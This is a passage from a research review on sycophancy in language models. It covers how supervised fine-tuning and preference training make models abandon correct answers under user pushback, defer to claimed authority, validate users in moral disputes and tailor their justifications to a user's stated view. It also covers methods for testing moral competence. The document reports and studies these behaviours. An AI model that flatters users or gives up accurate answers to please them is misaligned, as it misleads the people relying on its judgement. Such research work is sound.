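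The overall rebuttal scores combine opposite changes in the two subjects. Between the base model and the end of SFT, Tülu 3's rate of abandoning correct answers fell from 55% to 28% in mathematics but rose from 61% to 80% in medicine. The other two models changed in the same directions, although OLMo 3's medical rate rose only slightly. In SmolLM3, the fall in mathematics came from an extra training stage before SFT, which cut the rate from 66% to 8%. SFT then raised it to 37%. Perhaps a model can recheck a disputed calculation but has only its memory to rely on for a medical fact. Preference training then lowered the medical rate in all three models, by between 2.5 and 10 points.

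OLMo 3's largest rise after SFT came in the stage with verifiable rewards, which followed preference training. Its opinion score rose from 82% to 93.5%, and its score on political questions alone rose from 75% to 93%. Yang and colleagues do not explain the rise, and it is hard to see why an automatic check on a mathematics answer would teach a model to share a user's politics. The corresponding stage added only 1.5 points for Tülu 3. Approval at this stage can't be the cause unless a judging model supplied some of OLMo 3's rewards.

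### Kinder replies and moral verdicts

The advice test counts emotional validation as sycophancy, but validation can also be ordinary tact. Some of its prompts are Reddit posts by people asking whether they behaved badly, where other users had decided that they did. DPO made OLMo 3 more likely to validate these people (from 74% to 88%) and to avoid direct guidance (from 66% to 84%). It also made the model less likely to accept their framing of the situation (from 88% to 71%, compared with 65% for replies written by people). The overall score leaves out the changes in framing and guidance on these posts. A reviewer of the library essay who changed in the same way would be more reassuring and less direct, but would more often question whether the library reduced crime.

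*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes a method that could help distinguish tact from dishonesty. It uses a model of polite speech, developed for humans, in which a speaker balances being informative, being kind and giving a certain impression. The parameter φ describes the impression the speaker wants to give, from purely kind (φ = 0) to purely informative (φ = 1), and the parameters ω give the relative weights of the three goals. The paper estimates φ and ω from language models' answers in a polite speech task. Estimates from successive checkpoints could show whether a model had given up information for kindness or had only changed the impression it projects.

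When Yang and colleagues asked for a one-word verdict on the same Reddit posts, the results were worse. Tülu 3 cleared the poster in 95% of the cases where the community had blamed them after SFT, and in 99% after DPO. Given pairs of posts that told one conflict from each side, the DPO model cleared both parties 99% of the time, so its verdict hardly depended on the case. Preference training had the opposite effect on SmolLM3, whose rate of clearing blamed posters fell from 82% to 54%, partly because some answers gave no verdict. The rate rose to 66% in the final, merged model. Base models are a poor comparison here because they tend to give the same verdict every time. SmolLM3's base model blamed almost everyone, while OLMo 3's cleared almost everyone.

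### Looking for sycophancy in the training data

Yang and colleagues also tried to find out which training data make models sycophantic. For each of 450 prompts from the opinion test, they recorded the network's internal activations for an answer that agreed with the user and for one that disagreed. The average difference between the two gives a direction in the space of activations. They then ran samples of the training data through each finished model and measured how far along this direction the activations lay, with zero set at the average training example.

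SFT and preference data had similar average scores. They were equal for SmolLM3 (0.025), preference data scored higher for OLMo 3 (0.066 against 0.052), and SFT data scored higher for Tülu 3 (0.014 against 0.001). But SFT used 43 times as many examples for SmolLM3, 17 times as many for OLMo 3 and 7 times as many for Tülu 3. The four highest-scoring datasets in each pipeline also came from SFT. Yang and colleagues infer that models get most of their exposure to sycophantic material during SFT.

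There are good reasons to doubt this inference. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of school mathematics problems. In a typical one, a farmer named Mr. Johnson weighs his cows to check a news report. Nothing about it is sycophantic, so the direction must partly reflect something else, such as a cheerful tone or the presence of a named person. The researchers also added the direction to the models' activations to see if it changed their behaviour. In replies to 20 prompts that invited agreement, it made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 much more sycophantic but had almost no effect on OLMo 3. On the original two-option questions, adding the direction strongly made all three models side with the user less often. The researchers attribute this partly to a general tendency to answer "Agree", even when the user disagreed with the statement.

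Counting exposures also misrepresents how preference training works, because DPO learns from the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer. The preferred answers scored higher on the direction in all three pipelines, by 0.020 to 0.025 on average. The theory of Shapira and colleagues implies that a small but consistent difference in reward can change behaviour a lot. A few comparisons could therefore affect behaviour more than many examples to imitate.

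### Firmness, push and flips

The rebuttal test counts how often a model changes its answer, which depends on both how strongly the user's claim influences the model and how sure the model was beforehand. Yao and colleagues measured the two separately in 13 checkpoints from five families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the options.

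Let p0 be a probability without the added sentence and p the probability with it. For a model whose own answer is a and a suggestion in favour of x,

firmness = log p0(a) − log p0(x)

push = firmness − [log p(a) − log p(x)]

Firmness is how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one, and push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The model flips when the suggested answer becomes the most probable option, which requires a push at least as large as the firmness.

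Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the model's own answer is correct:

| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 60% | 95% |
| Probability of the wrong answer the user will suggest | 20% | 1% |
| Firmness | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| Push from the suggestion | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Remaining lead | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| Result | Flips | Keeps its answer |

The suggestion influences the post-trained model twice as much as the base model, but only the base model changes its answer. A test that counts changed answers would rate the post-trained model as less sycophantic.

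This pattern was common. Post-training multiplied the lead of a model's top answer over its second choice by between 2 and 20. In OLMo 2 the lead grew at every stage, and in Tülu 3 it grew during both SFT and DPO. Accuracy usually changed by only a few points. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the finished models typically gave their chosen answer a probability of 89% or more, but answered only 57–71% of the questions correctly. Preference training seems to have made these models more confident but not much more accurate. Firmness isn't good in itself, because it also makes wrong answers harder to correct.

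*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) used nearly the same measure on 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. It too found that training on instructions mainly made models firmer. But the effect on flips depended on size. Small models could become easier to mislead, while large ones usually became harder to mislead. Results from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters may therefore be a poor guide to the much larger models most people use. The study compared base models with finished ones, so it can't separate the effect of SFT from that of preference training.

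### Deference to a claim in the prompt

Yao and colleagues varied who made the claim and how forcefully. The base models already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong, and more to a user who insists than to one who suggests that an answer might be right. The researchers compared each base model with the finished models trained from it on ten such contrasts, using four datasets. Post-training often increased the effect, but its direction stayed the same in 196 of 200 cases. This kind of deference therefore comes from pretraining.

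Some deference is reasonable, since a professor's opinion is evidence about a question in their field. But the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which makes no claim about the answer, had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. An unreliable stranger influenced the base models about as much as this sentence did. Post-trained models discounted unreliable sources slightly, and Qwen2.5 models with at least 14 billion parameters did so much more. Post-training therefore seems to have made models take slightly more account of a source's reliability, instead of just responding to the mention of an option, although the comparison doesn't show which part of post-training did this.

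De Marez and colleagues also ranked sources by how often they made models flip. An expert did so in 55% of cases, a random person's testimony in 46%, and the opinion of a majority in only 21%. If the models were weighing evidence, a majority should count for more than a random person. The researchers attribute the flips to endorsement of an answer, because social information that endorsed nothing caused flips less than 1% of the time. However, their control sentences did not name an option either, and Yao and colleagues' findings on bare mentions suggest that naming the option may have caused some of the flips.

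The two studies disagree about how model size affects the push. De Marez and colleagues report that larger instruction-tuned models are less sensitive to pressure, whereas Yao and colleagues found that the push did not shrink with size in the Llama and Qwen models they tested. Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies measured the shift. More confident models tend to move further in raw log-odds, so De Marez and colleagues repeated their comparison of base and instruction-tuned models after adjusting each shift for the spread of that model's margins. Yao and colleagues report the raw values.

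### Capitulation in conversation

In a second experiment, Yao and colleagues had the user reply to each answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," giving no reason and suggesting no alternative. They divided each model's correct answers into five groups by firmness. With few exceptions, the base models dropped at most 20% of the answers in any group. The finished models dropped more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. Every post-trained checkpoint dropped correct answers more often than its base model at every level of firmness.

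Capitulation was already present after SFT. In Tülu 3 it was worst at that point, and preference training with DPO reduced it. In OLMo 2 it increased through SFT, DPO and the final stage.

The models were somewhat less likely to abandon firm answers after a bare objection, but firmness made much less difference when the user named another answer. If the user replied "I think the answer is B", the post-trained models switched to B in 61–100% of cases. The same sentence placed before the question changed only 12–52% of their answers. OLMo 2 switched on all of its firmest answers at each post-trained stage, and the finished Mistral and Llama 3.1 models switched on nearly all of theirs. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the objection as evidence would give up uncertain answers more readily than firm ones.

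The finished Qwen2.5 model gave up nearly all of the answers it held least firmly, but only about a quarter of those it held most firmly. On the firmest answers, it resisted the user more than its base model did. So post-training need not make a model give in to the user every time. Nobody knows which part of Qwen2.5's training caused the difference.

The claim that base models rarely capitulate needs some qualification. It rests on three base models, because OLMo 2's base model stopped answering with a letter once the conversation continued. Llama 3.1's base model switched about half the time when the user named an alternative answer, however firm its own answer had been. Yao and colleagues also cite Genadi and colleagues (2026), who found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters gave in to a bare challenge about half the time.

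The distinction between deference and capitulation explains much of the old disagreement. Perez et al. and Wei et al. put opinions in the prompt, which can sway even base models, while studies that attributed the behavior to later training often used conversations. The distinction doesn't explain why nostalgebraist and Perez et al. got different results on the same kind of test, so base models must also differ from one another.

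The design of Yang and colleagues' test affects how to interpret the base models' high rebuttal scores. Half of the rebuttals came before the question and half after the answer, so the score combines deference with capitulation. Each rebuttal named a wrong answer, and many supported it with an invented argument or citation. When the rebuttal came after the answer, the prompt for the base models also ended with the words "Revised Answer:", which probably encouraged them to change their answers.

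Yao and colleagues read only the first letter of an answer to a multiple-choice question, and their conversations end after one objection. Reasoning at length might help a model defend its answer, or lead the model to abandon it. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) extends their approach to 741 checkpoints, most of them from pretraining, across 30 model lineages. This gives a much finer record of when yielding develops, but it does not replace tests with longer conversations and free answers.

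### How neutral comparisons can teach capitulation

The effect of preference training seems to depend on how developers produce the comparisons. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3 on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then objected with messages such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The share of answers that became wrong rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, and stayed about the same during the stage with verifiable rewards.

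Yang and colleagues had tested the same two checkpoints and found that the rebuttal score rose only 3.3 points, from 60.5% to 63.8%. The gap between the two results is probably due to the kind of pressure used. DPO apparently made OLMo 3 much more responsive to a plain objection, but added little to the effect of an argument for a specific wrong answer, which already worked most of the time before DPO. The higher starting point does not explain the gap, because DPO multiplied the odds of giving in by about 3.5 in the experiment by Blank and colleagues, and the same factor would have raised the rebuttal score to 84%.

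OLMo 3's developers labelled nearly half of its comparisons without judging the answers. They had Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B each answer every prompt, then labelled the larger model's answer as preferred. For an equal number of comparisons, GPT-4.1 chose between answers from a pool of 23 models. Blank and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint on each group separately. Training on the pairs labelled by model size produced a capitulation rate of 35%, while training on the pairs judged by GPT-4.1 produced less than half of the original increase. When the researchers reversed the labels in the first group, so that the smaller model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

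Of the two teachers, Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as likely to capitulate as Qwen3-0.6B. To test whether this difference affected the student model, Blank and colleagues trained 15 versions with different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' capitulation rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. This fits the logic of DPO, because when one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two models give an answer.

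The comparisons looked harmless. Only 4% came from conversations with more than one exchange. A search of about 260,000 examples found 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and none of these showed a model giving in wrongly. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious comparisons had little effect on sycophancy. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) used another method of selecting examples in the same setting, and removing 30,000 comparisons again reduced sycophancy only slightly. Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly across the dataset.

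The correlation is imperfect evidence because larger models also tended to capitulate more, so the teacher that capitulated more was usually also the more capable one. The student may have learned something broader from the stronger teacher, such as paying closer attention to what the user says, and capitulated more as a side effect. Either way, checking individual comparisons for sycophantic answers would not have prevented the capitulation.

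Tülu 3's comparisons used answers from a varied pool of models, with a GPT model as judge. Its official DPO stage slightly reduced capitulation, which agrees with Yao and colleagues' results and Yang and colleagues' rebuttal scores. Blank and colleagues then kept Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint and prompts but replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, and capitulation more than doubled. Since the starting model, prompts and training method were the same, the source of the answers must have made the difference.

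### Whether SFT data passes on the effects of approval

Yang and colleagues suggest that human preferences may contribute less to sycophancy than developers' choices of data. But few of the comparisons in their three pipelines recorded human preferences. OLMo 3's came mostly from the difference in model size and from GPT-4.1, and Tülu 3's from a GPT judge. The names of SmolLM3's datasets suggest that it reused Tülu 3's comparisons and added pairs written by Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. The results are therefore evidence about a now-common kind of preference training, and much weaker evidence about the effect of rewarding answers that people like.

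A related problem is that frontier models wrote a sizable portion of the SFT data, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and those models had already been through preference training. Five of the 22 SFT datasets they scored for SmolLM3 have Qwen3-32B in their names, the teacher that capitulated so readily. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 both trained on WildChat, a collection of conversations between the public and ChatGPT. If training on approval made those assistants more agreeable, a new model could learn the same habit by imitating them during SFT, and anyone comparing checkpoints would attribute the habit to SFT.

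Blank and colleagues also trained OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint to imitate only the preferred answers, with no rejected ones for contrast. Capitulation still increased, though by less than half as much as with DPO. So a model can pick up some of the tendency to capitulate by imitating ordinary answers from a sycophantic assistant.

The scores that Yang and colleagues gave to individual datasets fit this explanation only loosely. Tülu 3's SFT data includes three collections written mainly by people (No Robots, OpenAssistant and Aya), and all three scored below the average for SFT data. OpenAssistant and Aya also scored below average in OLMo 3. SmolLM3's version of Aya, which had answers from Qwen3-32B, scored above SmolLM3's SFT average. But WildChat scored slightly below average in both OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and so did some machine-written mathematics problems. These datasets also differ in language,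 topic and tone, which the sycophancy direction may partly measure.

Even before SFT, the models have had some of this influence. Between pretraining and SFT, OLMo 3's developers trained it on a mixture that included reasoning written by Gemini and other assistants, along with Tülu 3's SFT examples as plain text. Recent web pages probably also contain a lot of assistant-written text. A base model from 2022 would have been trained on much less of it.

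Researchers could separate the effects of imitation from those of approval by training two copies of an older base model on the same prompts, one with answers written by people and the other with answers from a finished assistant. If only the second copy gave in to users, supervised fine-tuning would be passing on a habit that earlier preference training may have created. If both did, learning to answer as an assistant would be enough to produce the habit.

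## Behavioural tests that tell a principle from a shortcut

Comparing checkpoints can show when a behaviour appeared. To find out what a skill depends on, researchers can take a single finished model and change one part of the prompt at a time. If the model has learned the principle, its answer should change when the edit is relevant and stay the same otherwise. When a superficial cue favours one answer and the merits favour another, the model should choose the answer on its merits.

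An assistant can easily produce any one of these results for the wrong reason. If it finds fault with every essay, it ignores the author's pride, but it also ignores good evidence. If it distrusts proud authors, it will criticise the flawed library essay, but it will be just as hard on a sound one. Researchers therefore need to vary both the cue and the merits on the same material.

### A worked example

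In an invented example, researchers collect 100 essays with sound arguments and make a flawed version of each by deleting the decisive evidence, such as crime figures from comparable towns. They submit each version to the assistant twice, once with a neutral request and once with an added sentence saying the author is proud of the essay. Then they count how often the assistant's review approves of the argument, ignoring the review's warmth.

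| | Neutral author | Proud author | Effect of pride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound essay | 80% | 90% | +10 points |
| Flawed essay | 30% | 65% | +35 points |
| Effect of merit | 50 points | 25 points | |

Merit raises approval by an average of 37.5 points across the two kinds of author, and pride raises it by an average of 22.5 points across the two kinds of essay. A fully principled reviewer would have the same approval rates in both columns, and one that responded only to pride would have the same rates in both rows. This reviewer falls between the two but is closer to the principled one. When pride and merit conflict, it approves of the sound essay by a neutral author 80% of the time and the flawed essay by a proud author 65% of the time.

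Mentioning pride has a much larger effect on flawed essays than on sound ones, a difference statisticians call an interaction. A writer with a sound essay loses little by mentioning pride, but a writer with a flawed one is more than twice as likely to hear that the argument works. Part of this could be a ceiling effect, since approval of sound essays can't rise by more than 20 points. In log-odds, which have no ceiling, pride adds 0.8 for sound essays and 1.5 for flawed ones, so the interaction is weaker but still there.

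The interaction also takes more data to establish than the average effects. If the reviews are independent, 100 essays per cell give a standard error of about 4 points for each average effect and 8 for the 25-point interaction. With 20 essays per cell, the standard error of the interaction is about 19 points, so the result could easily be due to chance.

Researchers must also decide which cues are irrelevant, and this depends heavily on wording. Yao and colleagues included prompts in which a professor of the subject says the answer is B, and others in which the professor says it would make their day if the answer were B. Only the professor's belief is evidence, so a model that shifted equally towards B in both cases would be responding to the professor's status, or just to the letter B.

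### Claims and questions

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) changed only how the user phrases a point. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions without clear answers, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, and had a language model turn each into ten claims. Some claims were plain statements, while others expressed a belief or a conviction, attributed to either "I" or "the user". Half the claims affirmed the point and half denied it. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 440 questions and claims. Two language models then graded each answer for flattery, excessive agreement and three similar faults.

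Answers to questions showed almost no sycophancy, while answers to claims scored 24 percentage points higher. Claims stated as beliefs drew more sycophancy than plain statements, and those stated as convictions drew slightly more than beliefs. Claims in the first person also drew more sycophancy than claims about "the user".

Some of the 24 points may come from the scoring, because a question gives the assistant nothing to agree with. The differences among the claims don't have this problem, since the assistant can agree with any of them. The main comparison averages over the affirmed and denied versions. Comparing the two directly would be a stronger test, because an assistant that agrees both that al dente is preferable and that it isn't can't be reporting a view about pasta.

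The researchers also used this finding to reduce sycophancy. They had one model rewrite the claim as a question and pass it to another to answer, which worked much better than telling the model not to be sycophantic. Having a single model do both steps helped less, but still more than the plain instruction. An author who wants a useful review of the library essay would do better to ask whether the library reduced crime than to state that it did.

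A remedy for sycophancy can go too far. *SWAY* (2026) prompted models to reason counterfactually before answering, which brought its sycophancy score close to zero for most models. Claude Haiku overcorrected on some material and tended to disagree with the user. *SWAY* also added genuine evidence to the prompts to check whether models still responded to it. This check is essential because an assistant that has learned to ignore users will also ignore their good arguments.

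### What a test of moral competence needs

Moral judgement is harder to test because there is often no agreed answer to compare with. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., 2026), published in *Nature*, describes how to test it anyway. Co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, explained the paper's central distinction to his university's news site (UAB Reporter, 2026). Moral performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Moral competence is therefore a form of principled competence.

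The paper identifies three obstacles to testing for moral competence. The first is the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Training data includes the standard moral test questions and experts' commentary on them, so a good answer to a familiar dilemma is weak evidence of understanding. Haas and colleagues want adversarial tests that use new cases in which imitation would probably lead to the wrong answer.

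One of their cases involves a man who donates sperm so that his infertile son and the son's wife can have a child. The child would be the son's half-brother, and a model that reacts to the resemblance might condemn the arrangement as incest. In the Stanford lecture *Moral evaluations*, Moore and Gottlieb turn the case into a pair. In one version, the donation goes through a licensed clinic with everyone's consent. In the other, the father insists on sex with his son's wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. The second version adds deception and pressure but keeps the same family relationships, so a model that condemned both would be judging by those relationships.

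The next obstacle is moral multidimensionality, which means that many features of a situation can bear on a decision and that their relevance depends on context. In May's example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually fine when it protects a surprise party. Whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A test should therefore vary both relevant and irrelevant features within one scenario. Confirmatory tests complement the adversarial search for failures by looking for positive evidence that the model's answer depends on the relevant features.

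Format is another feature that shouldn't matter. May and his co-authors report that models have given opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a brief reply.

The last obstacle is moral pluralism, which affects the scoring. Norms differ between cultures and between fields such as medicine and law, so a change of country may be irrelevant in one scenario and decisive in another. May and his co-authors don't think a clever test can solve this, and suggest an international effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures. Until those exist, researchers will find it easier to show that a model's verdicts are inconsistent than to show that its consistent verdicts are acceptable.

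### Noticing what matters

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Few of those papers meet these standards.

| What the evaluation does | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Scores the model's verdicts | 68 |
| Uses a fixed set of cases | 66 |
| Compares verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
| Asks for a justification | 33 |
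| Measures consistency across similar or repeated cases | 28 |
| Tests whether the model can pick out or weigh the relevant features | 23 |
| Tests whether the model knows when it needs more information | 3 |
| Supplies raw information without picking out the moral features | 1 |

The last row concerns what Snoswell and colleagues call moral packaging. Someone who writes a test dilemma usually includes only the facts that matter, which does part of the model's task for it. Asking an assistant whether the library essay is fair to the town's teenagers directs its attention to them. A harder test would be to submit the essay without that question and see whether the assistant notices that the author blames the teenagers for the earlier crime without evidence.

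*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compared performance with and without packaging. Six language models and a group of ordinary people answered the same questions about moral scenarios. They had to identify the relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. In each of two experiments, almost 600 online assessors then compared pairs of answers and picked the better one on each of these five points.

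The first experiment used 12 published scenarios. The second used 12 unpublished ones based on everyday narratives. The researchers had removed morally loaded language from these, and the relevant facts were buried among irrelevant details. Professional philosophers also answered this second set.

Kilov and colleagues report the results as Bradley-Terry scores, with the ordinary people's answers set at zero. The table converts the scores for identifying relevant features into the chance that an assessor would prefer the model's answer to the human one.

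| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five points in the first experiment. In the second, three models did worse than people at identifying the relevant features, and two of those also did worse at weighing them. The models were about as good as people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions. We would expect this if they had learned how a moral argument goes but depended on the wording of the scenario to work out what the argument should be about.

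The differences are modest, however, and the researchers compared the models with the best of several human answers to each scenario, not with a typical one. Each model gave only 12 answers per experiment, which is a small basis for general claims about moral scenarios. The reversal also comes from comparing two experiments that used different scenarios and assessors of mostly different nationalities. Presenting the same scenarios with and without packaging would have isolated the effect of the packaging.

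A further difficulty is that the assessors were members of the public choosing the answer they thought better, much as raters do in preference training. The philosophers did no better than ordinary people by this measure. Perhaps philosophical training doesn't help with everyday dilemmas, or perhaps the assessors couldn't recognize when it did. Kilov and colleagues also acknowledge that differences in style may have influenced the choices. But the models presumably had a similar style in both experiments, so style alone can't easily explain why the models did worse in the second.

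### Grading the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) gives each dilemma its own marking scheme, so grading depends less on general impressions. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, and a second expert reviewed each scheme. In some scenarios the model advises someone, such as a person whose friend has cooked them an unappealing meal. In others the model must act on its own, for example when it could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

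Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically harmful to a good answer) to +3 (critically important). A language model checks which criteria an answer or its preceding reasoning meets. The marking scheme does not favour a particular verdict. When experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions about the same 30 scenarios, the two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, which is not a significant difference.

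MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review from the group behind Kilov and colleagues' experiments, reports that models met 77.5% of the criteria for avoiding harm but only 41.5% of those for logically integrating moral considerations. These scores don't establish the review's conclusion that models have learned to sound inoffensive without the reasoning to support it, because the two sets of criteria may not be equally difficult. An answer can avoid illegal or harmful advice by being cautious, but caution isn't enough to explain how two values interact.

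Neither a model's size nor its scores in mathematics, coding and science predicted its performance on *MoReBench*, which counts against the idea that moral reasoning simply comes with general ability. However, the automatic judge introduces error. Its F1 score, which combines missed and wrongly credited criteria, was only about 76% against human markings. Longer answers also have more chances to meet a criterion, so the benchmark reports a second score that corrects for length.

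A marking scheme can't show what the model would have written if the user had wanted the other conclusion. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 dilemmas from *MoReBench* in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*. Haas is a co-author, and the experiment carries out much of the roadmap.

They simulated conversations in which a user describes a dilemma, raises one consideration for an action and one against it, then asks what to do. They varied the order of the considerations, whether the user raised them in one message or two, and whether the user favoured the action, opposed it or expressed no view. They also added an irrelevant remark about the weather or a new relevant fact to some conversations, and wrote some of these additions in capital letters. This made 48,000 conversations across four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude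 Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro.

Another language model chose the relevant fact by looking for something that would count against the advice already given. For example, if the assistant had told a user to expose a holiday resort's unethical practices, the user might reply that they had no internet connection and were leaving in two hours. An assistant that ignored this would be consistent but too rigid.

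The models ignored the weather. But reordering the considerations changed their judgement in 13–22% of cases, and splitting them over two messages changed it in 10–24%. When the user stated a view, the models' judgements moved towards it by up to 6.5% on average. This last figure measures movement in one direction, while the others count changes in any direction, so the user's view isn't necessarily the weakest influence.

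Models also adapted their justifications to the user's view, which Tennant and colleagues call moral deliberative sycophancy. Someone who reads only one conversation will see a reasoned case for the verdict, but no sign that the assistant would have argued the opposite to a user with a different view.

A remark about the weather is a weak test because it is much easier to ignore than an author's pride. The order effects may include some noise, because commercial models don't always give the same answer twice, even at the most deterministic setting, and cost limited the researchers to one random seed. The user's own view, unlike the order, may deserve some weight in a dilemma where reasonable people disagree. For example, whether to eat a friend's bad cooking depends partly on how much the user minds.

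### Defining a concept and using it

The same gap can appear where right answers exist. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) argues that a few exam questions are enough to test whether a student understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who can define a concept properly, for example, can usually apply it too. If models go wrong in ways that people don't, a model could pass the exam without the understanding that a pass indicates in a student. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

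In the paper's best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, recognized that the word didn't rhyme.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, produce new ones or edit existing ones. On classification, the models had an average failure score of 0.55, where 0 is perfect and 1 matches guessing. Guessing gets half of these answers wrong, so the models misclassified more than a quarter of the examples.

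A correct definition is therefore weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a student. An assistant might explain well why a correlation doesn't establish a cause and still miss the problem in the library essay. But the results don't show that the models understood nothing. Their classifications were well above chance, and rhyming may be unusually hard for a system that processes text as tokens, without sound. A model that has the concept could also fail some tasks because they are harder than others.

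### Shallow dispositions or deliberation

Millière (2025), in *Normative conflicts and shallow AI alignment*, offers a general explanation of why models respond to the wrong features in normative questions. Developers use preference training to instil norms such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. These norms can conflict, and people who want to misuse a model can write requests that exploit these conflicts. Millière argues that models remain vulnerable to such requests because training reinforces shallow behavioural dispositions without giving models the capacity to notice that two norms conflict and work out which should prevail.

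Millière draws on moral psychology to compare language models with people, who also have quick reactions that others can exploit. But people can stop and deliberate, which makes them harder to manipulate. He thinks language models lack a robust version of this ability, and that training models to reason at length hasn't solved the problem.

His argument would imply that encouragement and candour are two dispositions that the library essay author's message may trigger. If the message stresses pride, the assistant would encourage the author instead of being candid. An assistant capable of deliberation would recognize the conflict and consider what the author needs. It might conclude that someone about to submit the essay especially needs to hear about the missing comparison.

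The argument depends on inferring a lack of capacity from a pattern of failures. One objection is that people rely on heuristics too. May notes that many of the tests researchers give to models were designed to reveal human biases. MINT Lab describes a study by Nunes and colleagues that compared the abstract values people and models endorsed with their judgements of concrete cases. The values explained between 1% and 10% of the variation in judgements for GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. They explained more for people, between 17% and 38%, but still left most of the variation unexplained.

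This reply weakens any argument that models lack moral competence because they are inconsistent, since the same standard would disqualify most people. It weakens Millière's argument less, because he grants that people have exploitable reactions and claims only that they can correct them by deliberating. To test his claim, researchers would have to give people and models the same conflicts, with and without time to reflect, and compare how much reflection helps. Tennant and colleagues' models were sensitive to order even with their reasoning modes on, but the study doesn't show how sensitive they would have been without them.

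Another reply is that these are failures of performance. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for this. The researchers took arguments from encyclopedia articles about three moral theories and asked models to recover the conclusion from the premises, or the premises from the conclusion. Twelve models had F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.51, where 1 would mean finding every expected claim and adding no others.

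The models' written reasoning suggested that they often followed the argument but misjudged the form of the answer. They listed several conclusions where the researchers expected one, or split a claim into two correct halves that the automatic judge marked wrong. In a follow-up with five models, telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to find raised its score on the premise-finding task from 0.51 to 0.66. When all five models received the same improved instructions, their average over both tasks rose from 0.51 to 0.58.

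So anyone who saw only the original scores would have underestimated these models. It is unclear by how much, because the automatic judge agreed only moderately with a human marker and nobody has measured how well people do. Failures to reconstruct a known argument are also easier to fix with better instructions than the failures in the other studies. A misunderstanding about format doesn't explain why a model's advice depends on which consideration the user mentions first.

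Newer models may also pass tests that older ones failed. Kilov and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and current models may not share their weakness with unpackaged scenarios. Dubois and colleagues found GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 much less sycophantic than the older GPT-4o. May doubts that current systems have moral competence but thinks future ones might. But Tennant and colleagues tested models from 2026, and none met all the criteria for robustness. Becoming less sensitive to one cue, such as flattery, evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will be less sensitive to another, such as order.

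### Familiar cases and recognizable tests

A model can also pass because its training data included the test material. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that this may be true of their published scenarios, so the better results in the first experiment could partly reflect memory. Kierans and colleagues found more direct evidence of prior knowledge. When they removed the encyclopedia passage and left only the premises, models recovered the conclusions about as well as before, and sometimes better, apparently because they had already learned the arguments.

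*MoReBench* keeps half of its scenarios private to limit this problem. But many of its scenarios come from two earlier collections, DailyDilemmas and AIRiskDilemmas, so keeping the marking schemes secret doesn't make the dilemmas new.

Changing the details of a case helps, but memory can distort those results too. A model that remembers the usual verdict on a dilemma will stick to it when the order changes or the user objects, and so will look principled. It should do worse when a relevant fact changes, because the remembered verdict is then wrong. This is another reason to include relevant changes in every consistency test.

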